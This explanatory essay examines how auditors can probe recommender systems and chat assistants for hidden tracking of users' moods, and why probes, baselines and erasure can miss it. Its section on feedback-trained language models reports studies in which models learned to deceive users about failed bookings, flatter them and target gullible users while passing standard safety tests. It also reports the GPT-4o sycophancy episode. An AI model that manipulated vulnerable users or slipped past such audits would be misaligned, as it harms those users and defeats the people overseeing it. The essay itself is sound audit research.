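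Allchin also tested whether networks use the information that probes find. In a task where the symbols had to end in 101, a probe could read the state, but the networks still played poorly. Allchin edited the activations as if the state had changed and checked whether the chosen action changed to match. Across five networks, it did in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for edits of the same size in a random direction. In two of the five, the state edits had no more effect than the random ones, so the state was readable but there was no sign that it guided the action. In seven networks that Allchin had trained to predict the state, the action changed to match in 32% to 68% of cases.

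### What theorems about world models cover

Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, presented as showing that controlling something well requires a model of it, shows much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a good controller has a deterministic policy, and it counts that policy as a model even if it takes the same action in every state. By that standard, a company that polls all its customers, whatever their mood, would have a model of their moods. The theorem therefore gives little support to the argument that a system which profits from people's moods must contain a model of them.

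Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that can pursue many different goals. Such an agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps, and picks its actions accordingly. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition function, the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Their first theorem shows how to recover this estimate from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

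√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here δ is the largest proportion by which the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible. For a transition with a probability of one half and a δ of 10%, the largest possible error is about 0.75 when n is 2, which is too large to be useful, and about 0.11 when n is 50.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a marketing agent can aim either for at most k purchases from the next 10 messages or for more than k, and its first action shows which it has picked. If it reliably picks the easier goal, its choice will switch as k rises. A switch at around 3 means each message has about a 30% chance of producing a purchase. The agent needs this information to choose well, so anyone who can set its goals can extract it from the agent's choices.

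The second theorem concerns myopic agents, which pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues show that even an optimal myopic agent's policy gives no useful bounds on any transition probability, so such an agent does not need to learn a world model. The shopping app's bandit is myopic because it counts only purchases that follow directly from a message.

Neither theorem covers LinkedIn's long-horizon networks. They optimize for more than the next step, but they have one fixed reward, whereas the first theorem requires an agent that succeeds at many goals. That theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything relevant about its surroundings. Mood is a hidden variable, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about such variables.

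*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent fully observes its environment. The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, but it assumes goals that refer to the true, hidden states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. A company rewards its system for observed purchases and visits, not for making customers sad or calm. The extended theorem therefore gives the least support for a world model in the case that matters for mood.

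A more basic limit is that these theorems concern transition models, which describe how situations change after an action, and not whether a network encodes the current state. Richens and colleagues distinguish their definition of a world model from research on representations of the state alone. A system could contain accurate odds that an ignored message will annoy a calm customer, without any estimate of whether a particular customer is annoyed now. It could also encode a customer's current mood but nothing about how messages change it. The theorems also don't show that an agent uses its world model, for example to plan.

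### Conditions that favour a mood variable

A network is more likely to form a mood variable when inferring mood requires memory. One late login is weak evidence, but three late nights followed by a day of silence might be a sign that someone is low. A network that reads the whole sequence could combine these signs, just as the networks in the corridor problem learned to retain an observation from the start. Uber's model receives histories that engineers have already summarised by weekday and mealtime, so little of the sequence remains. LinkedIn's decision transformer is more likely to form such a variable because it uses the last four decision points, although these are only a few hours apart and a mood can last for days.

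Long horizons matter because moods outlast single messages. If a customer stays low for three days, a system that estimates this once can use the estimate for several decisions. The system's own actions can also change how people feel, as in the example of the annoying morning message, and so affect what it earns later. A system that counts only the next hour's sales gains nothing from tracking these later effects.

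Varied tasks make it harder for the network to merge mood with other causes. If the app only chooses whether to send a message, a payday morning and 11 p.m. on an ordinary day can share one score. But if the app also chooses the wording, and "you deserve a treat" works best at 11 p.m. while "new arrivals this month" works best on payday, the network has to separate the two moments. If the app selects products and discounts too, the network must also separate moments that call for different products or discounts.

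The app could still make these distinctions using the date and the hour, and its groups might not correspond to moods. One group might be tired parents, some content and others miserable. But the more decisions depend on how a customer feels, the more a network gains from a single internal pattern that tracks feeling and informs them all. If such a pattern rises when customers are low, stays flat on paydays, and influences the app's choice of hour, wording and product, it is a mood variable in the full sense.

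## What a probe for mood can miss

If a network has a mood variable, an auditor should be able to find it with a probe. But a probe could find nothing in the shopping app's activations even though the app follows people's moods. If the app's messages follow mood, every layer through which the whole decision passes must carry some information about mood. When a probe misses that information, the fault lies in how the auditor ran the audit.

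### The steps of a leakage audit

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, gave a working definition of leakage. An attribute has leaked if someone can train a new classifier to predict it from a network's internal representation with better than chance accuracy. They studied the race, gender and age of Twitter users, but an audit for mood would follow the same steps:

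1. Collect labels. The auditor asks a sample of customers how they feel at different times and sorts the answers into susceptible and ordinary moments.
2. Record the network's activations at each of those moments, from one or more layers.
3. Train a probe on some of the customers and test it on the others.
4. Compare the probe's score with a baseline, such as always guessing the more common mood, or a second probe that sees only simple inputs like the hour.
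5. Decide. The system fails the audit if the probe beats the baseline by more than chance would explain.

The auditor has to train a new probe because a company's own check may be too lenient. Elazar and Goldberg tried to remove information about race from a network by training it against a second network that predicted race from the first one's activations. The second network's final accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. But a new classifier with the same design, trained afterwards on the same activations, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the training.

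According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Belinkov, a probe's score depends on the choice of probe and labelled data as well as on the network, and a score such as 87.8% means little until we know what to compare it with.

### Why the information has to be there

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. According to a basic result called the data-processing inequality, processing can lose information but never add any. The app's inputs correlate with mood, the network computes its activations from the inputs, and the action follows from the activations. Therefore:

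I(mood; inputs) ≥ I(mood; activations) ≥ I(mood; action)

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used the left half of this chain to show that a language model's representation of a sentence can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence itself. The right half matters more for an audit because it shows that every layer, not just the last, must carry at least as much information about mood as the decision does.

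In the example with two sending times, the app sends at 11 p.m. and not at 10 a.m., so its action reveals the hour. The action therefore carries as much information about mood as the hour does, about 0.09 bits. If the hour is the only input, every layer between the input and the action must carry exactly that amount.

A failed probe cannot show that this information is absent. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a probe gives only a lower bound:

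I(mood; activations) ≥ H(mood) − loss

Here H(mood) is the initial uncertainty about mood, and the loss is the average number of bits of uncertainty left after the probe's predictions, including a penalty for its mistakes. A bad probe has a high loss, which puts the bound at or below zero no matter what the activations contain.

### Auditing the app with two sending times

Suppose the auditor collects equal numbers of labelled moments at 10 a.m. and 11 p.m., and 10% of the morning moments and 40% of the evening moments are susceptible, which is 25% overall. The best possible probe reads the hour from the activations. Because both rates are below 50%, it predicts "not susceptible" at either hour and is right 75% of the time. Always predicting "not susceptible" without looking at the network would be just as accurate.

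Allchin scores probes by how much of the possible improvement over such guessing they achieve:

recovery = (accuracy − share of the most common state) / (1 − share of the most common state)

For the app, recovery is (0.75 − 0.75) / 0.25, or zero. Allchin also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each state, which is a useful precaution when one state is much more common. If the auditor sets the probe to output "susceptible" whenever it reads 11 p.m., the probe correctly identifies 80% of susceptible moments and 60% of ordinary ones, for a balanced accuracy of 70%.

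Another common measure, the AUC, doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen susceptible moment a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. In 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs, the susceptible moment is in the evening and the ordinary one is in the morning. In another 44%, both are at the same hour, so their scores tie. The AUC is therefore 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, where chance would give 0.50.

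| Measure | Constant guess | Probe on the activations | Baseline given only the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy, adjusted cut-off | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Information about mood | 0 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.09 bits |

An auditor who looks only at accuracy will pass the app. An auditor who uses the AUC will notice the 0.70, but will probably then ask whether the network has learned anything beyond the time of day. The time-of-day baseline also scores 0.70, so the network adds nothing, and this auditor will pass the app too.

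There are good reasons to make this comparison. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, even developed a more careful version of it. They train one probe on the baseline and the activations together, train another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations, and subtract:

gain = score(hour, activations) − score(hour, zeros)

This avoids penalising a network for lacking something the baseline already has. When the researchers simply subtracted a baseline's score, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a language model. With the new method, they found that the part of this information missing from the input layer lasted much deeper into the network.

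For the app, the gain is zero by either method. This is correct, because the network has no information about anyone's mood beyond what the time of day provides. But the app reaches susceptible people through the time of day, so an auditor who subtracts what the hour explains also removes the whole mechanism from the result.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used controls that have the same effect. The researchers trained probes to separate successful from failed internal states taken from a language model's chain of reasoning. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position in the chain. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284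 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another. If an auditor shuffled the app's mood labels among moments at the same hour, the real probe and the control would both score 0.70.

Balancing the data can hide the problem more completely. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their classifier on data with equal numbers of each protected group within each category of the main task, because otherwise it could have guessed gender well from a tweet's sentiment alone. An auditor who copied this design would select equal numbers of susceptible and ordinary moments at each hour. The hour would then no longer predict mood in the audit data, and the best probe would score 50%. But in real use, the app would still send a message at 80% of susceptible moments and only 40% of ordinary ones.

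### Simple and powerful probes

Probes can also give false alarms, because a powerful probe may learn a task from its own training data instead of reading the answer from the network. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define "selectivity" as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

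They tested probes on the language model ELMo, with parts of speech as the real task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high score was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

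The same could happen in a mood audit. A powerful probe might recognise individual customers from their purchase histories and memorise which of them tend to feel low. The auditor could check for this by giving each customer a fixed random label and seeing how well the probe learns it. This kind of check remains standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, recommends it. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes identified almost perfectly whether a network had received an even or odd number of 1s, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50% accuracy.

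But an auditor who uses only simple probes to avoid memorisation can miss information that a more powerful probe would find. Suppose half the app's customers are like the nurse who works nights, with a 40% chance of being susceptible at 10 a.m. and 10% at 11 p.m., and the other half have the opposite pattern. The hour alone then carries no information about mood, because 25% of all customers are susceptible at each time. The type of customer alone carries none either, so a probe has to combine the two to learn anything about mood.

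If an early layer stores the hour and the type of customer separately, a linear probe for mood on that layer will have an AUC of exactly 0.50, because no weighted sum of the two can separate the combinations that predict mood. A probe with a hidden layer can reach 0.70, as can a linear probe on the last layer, where the network has already combined the hour and customer type into a decision to send.

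Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes and recommend the one that predicts best, because it gives the tightest bound on the information. Hewitt and colleagues object that the measure should count only information that a chosen family of probes can extract. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but nobody without the key can use it. Control tasks also gave a puzzling result in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on the control task. That score made it look like the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

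The right choice of probe depends on which mistake would be worse. A researcher who wants to claim that a network represents grammar should worry about memorisation, but an auditor who wants to clear a company of exploiting moods should worry more about missing a representation of mood. The auditor should try powerful probes on several layers before concluding that there isn't one.

### Too few labels, or biased ones

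The app needed about 1,070 messages at each hour to learn that evenings were better. By the same formula, the auditor needs only about 29 mood labels at each hour to see why, since that is enough to distinguish a susceptible share of 40% from one of 10%.

Scarce labels become a serious problem when mood varies less. In the example based on the weekly rhythm on Twitter, 25% of customers were susceptible in the morning and 26.75% in the evening. The auditor would need about 9,800 labels at each hour to detect this difference. The app needed about 320,000 messages at each hour, but it records their results automatically. Every mood label requires a customer to answer a question. A small audit may therefore find nothing even though the app has enough data to learn from the difference.

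Bias in the answers may matter more than their number. If susceptible customers answer less often, but equally so at both hours, the AUC stays at 0.70, because those who answer are still split between the two hours in the same proportions. The answers can mislead when the response rate depends on mood and hour together. Suppose customers who are tired and low at 11 p.m. answer one-sixth as often as everyone else. Only 10% of the evening answers will then come from susceptible customers, the same as in the morning, so the hour will appear unrelated to mood.

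The auditor also has to decide what to look for. Belinkov notes that a probe can test only for properties researchers have defined in advance, and that the effect of the size and makeup of the labelled data is not well understood. If the questionnaire measures sadness but the app's evening sales come mainly from bored customers, a probe for sadness may find nothing. Labels derived from behaviour, like those in ESMR, carry the opposite risk, because a probe may recover them easily even if they don't correspond to real moods.

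### Decisions made outside the probed network

The data-processing inequality applies only to layers through which the whole decision passes. In a commercial system, the neural network may make only part of the decision. Suppose the app stores the best hour for each customer in a table and uses its network only to choose which product to show. The network then doesn't need the hour, and a probe for mood could correctly find nothing in its activations. The app would still message the nurse at 10 a.m., because the table sets the time.

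Thresholds can have the same effect. An auditor who probed only Twitter's model of opens would miss the separate table of thresholds, and therefore whatever a streak reveals about the person's week. At Douyin, auditing only the execution model would miss the delays that the planning model sets.

The remedy is to apply the probe to everything that affects the action, including stored tables, thresholds and the scheduler's clock. This may be hard for companies because different teams often own these parts, and some are ordinary settings that nobody thinks of as a model.

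### Merged causes and polling

When a network merges mood with other causes of sales, a probe finds less information about mood. In the payday example, a morning message brings the same uplift as an evening one, although only 10% of customers are susceptible then. Suppose half of all moments have an uplift of 4.6 points, split equally between evenings and payday mornings, and the other half are ordinary mornings. If the network's last layer holds only the uplift, the best AUC a probe for mood can reach there is 0.63.

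The app messages 71% of susceptible customers and only 45% of ordinary ones. But a baseline that uses the date and hour can still tell evenings from paydays and scores 0.69, so subtracting it from the probe's score would give a negative result. That would wrongly suggest that the network has less to do with mood than the date and hour do.

Polling is the one case where no probe of the decision can succeed. If the app sends at every hour regardless of mood, its action carries zero bits about mood and the data-processing inequality guarantees nothing. The audit would then be right to find nothing in the timing. But 77% of the added purchases would still come from susceptible customers. (If the polling app's network receives the hour for some other purpose, a probe on its activations could still score 0.70, just as it does for an app that targets evenings.)

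### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Researchers have tried to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds by removing that information and seeing what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) call this *Amnesic Probing*. They train a linear probe, remove the direction it relies on from the activations, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common answer. If the network then performs worse at its own task, they conclude it was using the information. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

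"Amnesic Probing" tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses the information that probes find in it. A probe could tell whether a word ended a phrase with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for constant guessing. But removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.3%. Removing detailed information about parts of speech cut that accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing random directions from BERT's representations cut it only to 56.5%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property would reduce BERT's accuracy.

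Elazar and colleagues also argue that if a probe does no better than chance, the network cannot be using the information. The shopping app is a counterexample if "chance" means constant guessing. The best probe for mood is no more accurate than a constant guess, yet the app's decision depends entirely on the hour, which makes mood predictable. Their procedure ends when a probe comes within one point of constant guessing, so it would stop before removing anything. The auditor would then see no change in the app's behaviour and wrongly conclude that the information was unused.

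Removing a direction can also mislead because a network may keep the same information in several directions and work as before when one is removed. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs something.

### Erasing mood while keeping the hour

A company that fails an audit might try to erase mood from its network. Research on recommender systems shows that erasure can work at least partly for lasting attributes. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) tried to remove gender from a system that turns each person's history of films or music into a compact profile. After removal, the balanced accuracy of a new classifier identifying gender from the profile fell from 0.707 to 0.572 for films and from 0.717 to 0.609 for music, still above the 0.5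 expected from guessing.

Later methods did better. *Making Users Indistinguishable* (2023) started from profiles that revealed gender with an average accuracy of 0.68 and hid it without making recommendations worse. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024) tested its profiles with five kinds of classifier, which identified gender with balanced accuracies of 0.63 to 0.76 before removal and 0.49 to 0.51, close to chance, after the best-balanced of its methods.

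Such methods clean a person's stored profile, but the app's problem comes from the hour, which isn't in the profile. The system may also need the hour for legitimate reasons, such as not waking people at 3 a.m. Suppose the app once used diary data, and its network has one direction for the diary's mood score and another for the hour. Even if engineers erase the mood direction completely, the network can still detect when it is 11 p.m. If the app keeps sending at that hour, 87% of the added purchases will still come from susceptible customers.

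In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma define a feature as belonging to a concept if it changes when the concept changes. By their definition, successful removal deletes these features and leaves the rest alone. A clock shows the same time whatever a customer's mood, so the hour does not belong to mood and a perfect eraser would keep it. Restlessness may make a customer open the app more often, so a count of those openings may belong to mood. Erasing that count would stop the app from singling out restless customers, but the app could still write to everyone in the evening.

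An eraser that relies on a probe may remove features of the main task along with the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that when a concept correlates with the main task, a probe for the concept may also use the task's features, even if the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Removing what the probe uses then makes the model worse at the task. They tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. On a synthetic dataset, repeated removal eventually reduced every classifier to random guessing.

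Stopping early could instead leave a classifier that depended on the concept more than before. This happened in one case where the concept and the task label agreed 80% of the time and removal stopped when accuracy began to fall. The same results undermine amnesic probing, because performance can drop after a concept is removed even if the network never used it.

In the app, mood and the decision to send are correlated because both vary with the hour. A probe-based eraser might therefore remove the hour along with mood, and the app could no longer favor evenings. That would end the targeting, but the network would also be unable to avoid sending at 3 a.m. Engineers would probably notice and restore the hour, or let a scheduler with its own clock choose the time, and the old pattern could return.

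### What a clean audit of the inputs establishes

A list of inputs without a mood column shows that the company does not give its system measured moods. If the inputs also predict mood no better than the hour does, an auditor can conclude that the system cannot tell a customer's unusually bad Tuesday from an ordinary one, and that nobody who gains access to its data can infer an individual's mood any better than from the hour alone. Customers have good reason to care about both limits, even if the app still writes to them at 11 p.m.

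To show that timing does not follow mood, the auditor must treat the hour as a suspect input instead of subtracting it. The company can then use the data-processing inequality to argue that if all the inputs together, including stored tables and the clock, carry no information about mood, no action the system computes from them can carry any. With hundreds of inputs, a classifier's failure to predict mood does not prove that they carry no information about it, for the same reason that a probe's failure does not. But with only two hours to compare, the auditor can count how many customers are susceptible at each.

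Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 unbiased answers at each hour and finds that 25% of customers are susceptible at both. The margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points. In the app's example, a gap that large would change the uplift by about a third of a percentage point, and choosing the evening could raise the share of added purchases made at susceptible moments from 77% to about 79%. The audit would show that timing hardly matters, but at least 77% of the added purchases would still be made at susceptible moments.

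## Language models trained on user feedback

The shopping app records the hour and what each customer has bought. A chat assistant also receives what people write, and they often write about how they feel. Suppose the app adds an assistant that answers questions about products, and a customer types, "Awful day. Is the green jacket worth it?" The language model's input now includes the customer's mood, although no engineer added a mood column. If the company trains the model on customers' ratings or purchases, the model may learn to comfort unhappy customers, sell them more, or both.

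### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model trained on reward learns to single out users it can exploit. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users played by a second language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.

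They then trained the model on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the rejected ones less likely. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same question, so it suits the feedback that chat services collect. The updated model then began the next round.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
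| Therapy | Wants to drink, gamble, steal or the like | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To lie that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a politically charged question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, despite its safety training. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

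In these runs every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, so they repeated the therapy runs with mixed populations, in which as few as 2% of users were gameable. The model saw notes that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in gameable users and responded appropriately to the vast majority of the rest.

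In one comparison, a man admitted to shouting at his sous-chef and snapping at his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to help him find its causes. When the notes described him as gullible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

In a blog post also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers add that the model harmed gameable users almost equally often whatever their share of the population. They suggest the number of examples matters more than the share. If 2% of a service's million rated conversations came from gameable users, the model would still have 20,000 examples to learn from.

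### How the model tells users apart

A simple calculation shows why the model needs a cue when gameable users are rare. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the model has read. Suppose a harmful reply gains g points of reward with a gameable user and loses l points with anyone else. It then pays on average if:

q > l / (g + l)

This rule works like the shopping app's 22% threshold for susceptible customers. If the gain g and the loss l are equal, harmful replies increase the average reward only when q exceeds 50%. Without any cue, q is 2% for everyone, so harmful replies increase it only if the loss is less than a forty-ninth of the gain. The notes raise q to nearly 100% for some users and lower it to nearly zero for the others, so the model gets the most reward by treating the two groups differently.

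Williams and colleagues also tried other cues in tests where half of the users were gameable. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the notes described gameable users as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the model more careful at first. Reward can therefore teach a language model to use an arbitrary proxy, as it teaches the shopping app to use the hour, even when the model could understand a more direct description.

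In another version, both groups of users began with identical notes and messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. After training, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% with the others. The model had learned to distinguish the two groups from a short exchange, though it made many mistakes.

Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common gameable users are. If only 2% of users were gameable and the model kept the same rates, about 93% of its harmful conversations would be with users who disliked them. Reward would then push it to be more cautious.

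### Safety tests and attempted fixes

The targeting hardly showed up in standard tests. One test measured how often at least one of the model's 25 completions of an unfinished sentence was toxic. This happened for 12% of the sentences before training, 18% after therapy training in which every user was gameable, and 10% after training in which only 2% of users were gameable. Scores on two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them, also stayed about the same in the 2% condition. The test prompts contained no notes about gullible users, so nothing in them would prompt the model to behave as it did with its targets.

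Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made the tests more misleading. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they reduced harmful behaviour only slightly. But in the therapy setting they lowered the toxicity figure to 4%, so a harmful model scored better than the original.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. This helped in some settings, but no version of the veto worked best in all of them. In the therapy setting, the model still learned extreme behaviour from the borderline replies that remained, and by the end the veto was rejecting almost all of its conversations. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to persuade users that they didn't want the ticket. Such persuasion, for example asking whether subtitles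 might be tiring, is harder to catch than an invented booking.

### From lasting traits to passing distress

The experiment shows that reward can teach a model to target a minority, but not that companies' models target real people in this way. Language models supplied all the feedback, and most conversations lasted one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to make the model much more harmful. Williams and colleagues argue that the result still matters if a small fraction of real users would reward harmful answers, which is plausible.

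The results are also limited as evidence about mood, because the traits the researchers wrote into the notes, gullibility and dependence, are lasting ones. Gameable and independent users both described shame, anger and anxiety, so passing moods did not distinguish the two groups. An experiment on whether people are more susceptible at certain moments would have to use the same person on good and bad days, with feedback that changed to match.

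Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, came closer to studying passing moods but did not train their models on reward. They had 15 language models act as a company's assistant and advise a customer choosing between two options. They first recorded which option each model recommended, then instructed it to get the customer to take the other one. Some customers wrote that they felt very anxious and couldn't think straight, while others wrote that they were calm.

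The researchers counted a reply as exploitative if it used what the customer had disclosed to push the company's option. In the nine open models, the instruction increased such replies by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. This gap was 11.6 percentage points when the prompt also promised the model points for success and told it to consider the customer's wants and fears. The newest Gemini model had a gap of 19.4 percentage points with the instruction alone.

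These customers were also simulated, and the study measured what the assistants wrote, not what anyone bought. Nor does it replicate the earlier experiment, because the assistants were instructed to pursue the goal. But it suggests that many models can already use a customer's distress to pursue a sales goal, so training on sales would only have to make them do it more often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

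On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

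Most of the checks before release had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' response. A trial that measures approval will favour a model that has learned to win it, so this trial could not have caught the problem.

The case is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiment is. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause. OpenAI also didn't report whether the model treated people differently when they were upset. A model that fuels anger is responding to anger in the user's message, so its replies probably depended on the user's emotional state to some degree. But a model that agreed with everyone about everything would also fuel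 angry people's anger, without treating them differently from anyone else.

### Emotion inside language models

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Someone who has written "awful day" is likely to continue differently from someone who has written "great news", so a model that tracks the writer's mood will predict better. We therefore expect language models to encode emotion before reward training begins.

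*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can reliably tell emotions apart using activations from many layers. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that the patterns for emotions point in consistent directions across layers, datasets and languages. These patterns are also "distributed and redundant", meaning that no single neuron or layer holds them.

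Other researchers have changed these patterns by steering, which means adding a direction associated with an emotion to the model's activations while it writes. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour in the expected way in all nine models tested. Five of these were base models, which were not trained to be helpful or to win approval. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) describes similar experiments on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the model families that Williams and colleagues used.

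A direction that makes a model write sad text might represent the tone of the model's reply, the emotion in a passage, or the mood of the person it is talking to. These often occur together, since a sad message tends to get a sympathetic reply. The steering results show that language models contain usable information about emotion, but an auditor would still have to check that a given direction tracks the customer's mood.

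### When a probe raises a false alarm

The shopping app could pass a leakage audit even while its messages varied with users' moods. Because a model that reads "awful day" will encode something about it, the chat assistant would probably fail the same audit even if it never exploited anyone.

The assistant may also have good reasons to use information about the customer's mood. It could reply more gently, keep its answer short, or mention that customers can return the jacket within 30 days. If a probe would find a representation of mood in 99% of exploitative assistants and also in 99% of considerate ones, finding it doesn't help the auditor tell which kind an assistant is.

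Reading a reply doesn't always show whether it exploits someone, because comforting replies can use similar words. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise replies that used a customer's situation to push an option. The classifiers missed more of these replies when the customer had disclosed a vulnerability, possibly because kind replies mention the customer's troubles too.

The model's stated reasons are no more reliable. Williams and colleagues asked one of their trained models to write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when it recommended methamphetamine. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer.

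### Editing the activations

To find out whether a model uses information about mood, an auditor can change that information inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a probe separates low customers from ordinary ones along a direction v, scaled to length 1. If h is the list of activations for a low customer, the auditor replaces it with:

h′ = h + (c − v · h) v

Here v · h is the strength of the low-mood pattern, and c is its average strength for ordinary customers. The edit sets the pattern's strength to c without changing anything at right angles to v or the customer's message. The auditor then has the model answer many messages with and without the edit and compares the replies.

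The table shows what this could reveal about two versions of the assistant. The figures are invented.

| | Considerate version | Exploitative version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of a probe for low mood | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gentle replies to low customers | 80% | 80% |
| The same after the edit | 20% | 20% |
| Recommends the jacket to ordinary customers | 30% | 30% |
| Recommends it to low customers | 30% | 60% |
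| The same after the edit | 30% | 30% |

Both versions get the same probe score and use mood to choose their tone, but only the exploitative version also uses mood to decide what to recommend. An auditor who measured only tone would see no difference between them, so the test has to measure recommendations. By the formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a fall from 60% to 30% would take about 40 replies with the edit and 40 without, and detecting a fall from 35% to 30% would take about 1,370 of each.

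The auditor should first confirm that steering along the direction produces the state it is labeled with. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes one such check, apparently for states of the model itself and not of its users. The researchers steered replies along each probe's direction, and another model judged which of two replies showed more of the intended state. The judge was right in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state, compared with 50% for guessing. A mood audit also needs edits of the same size in random directions for comparison, as in Allchin's experiments, because any large change to the activations can disrupt a model's answers.

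If the edit changes nothing, the model may still use mood. Other copies of the pattern may survive, and later layers can use the customer's words to rebuild what the auditor removed. The model may also rely on a proxy, as did the model that learned to target users who liked red. Editing a pattern for gullibility might not have affected that model. Editing many layers and every word position reduces the first two problems but is more likely to disrupt something else.

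If the edit changes the recommendations, the auditor still has to decide whether the change is good or bad for customers. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini used customers' money worries to push the company's option less often than it used the statement that money was no issue. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Editing out such a model's information about money worries could make it sell more to people who can't afford to buy. The test would then show that the model used the information, even though removing it would leave those customers worse off.

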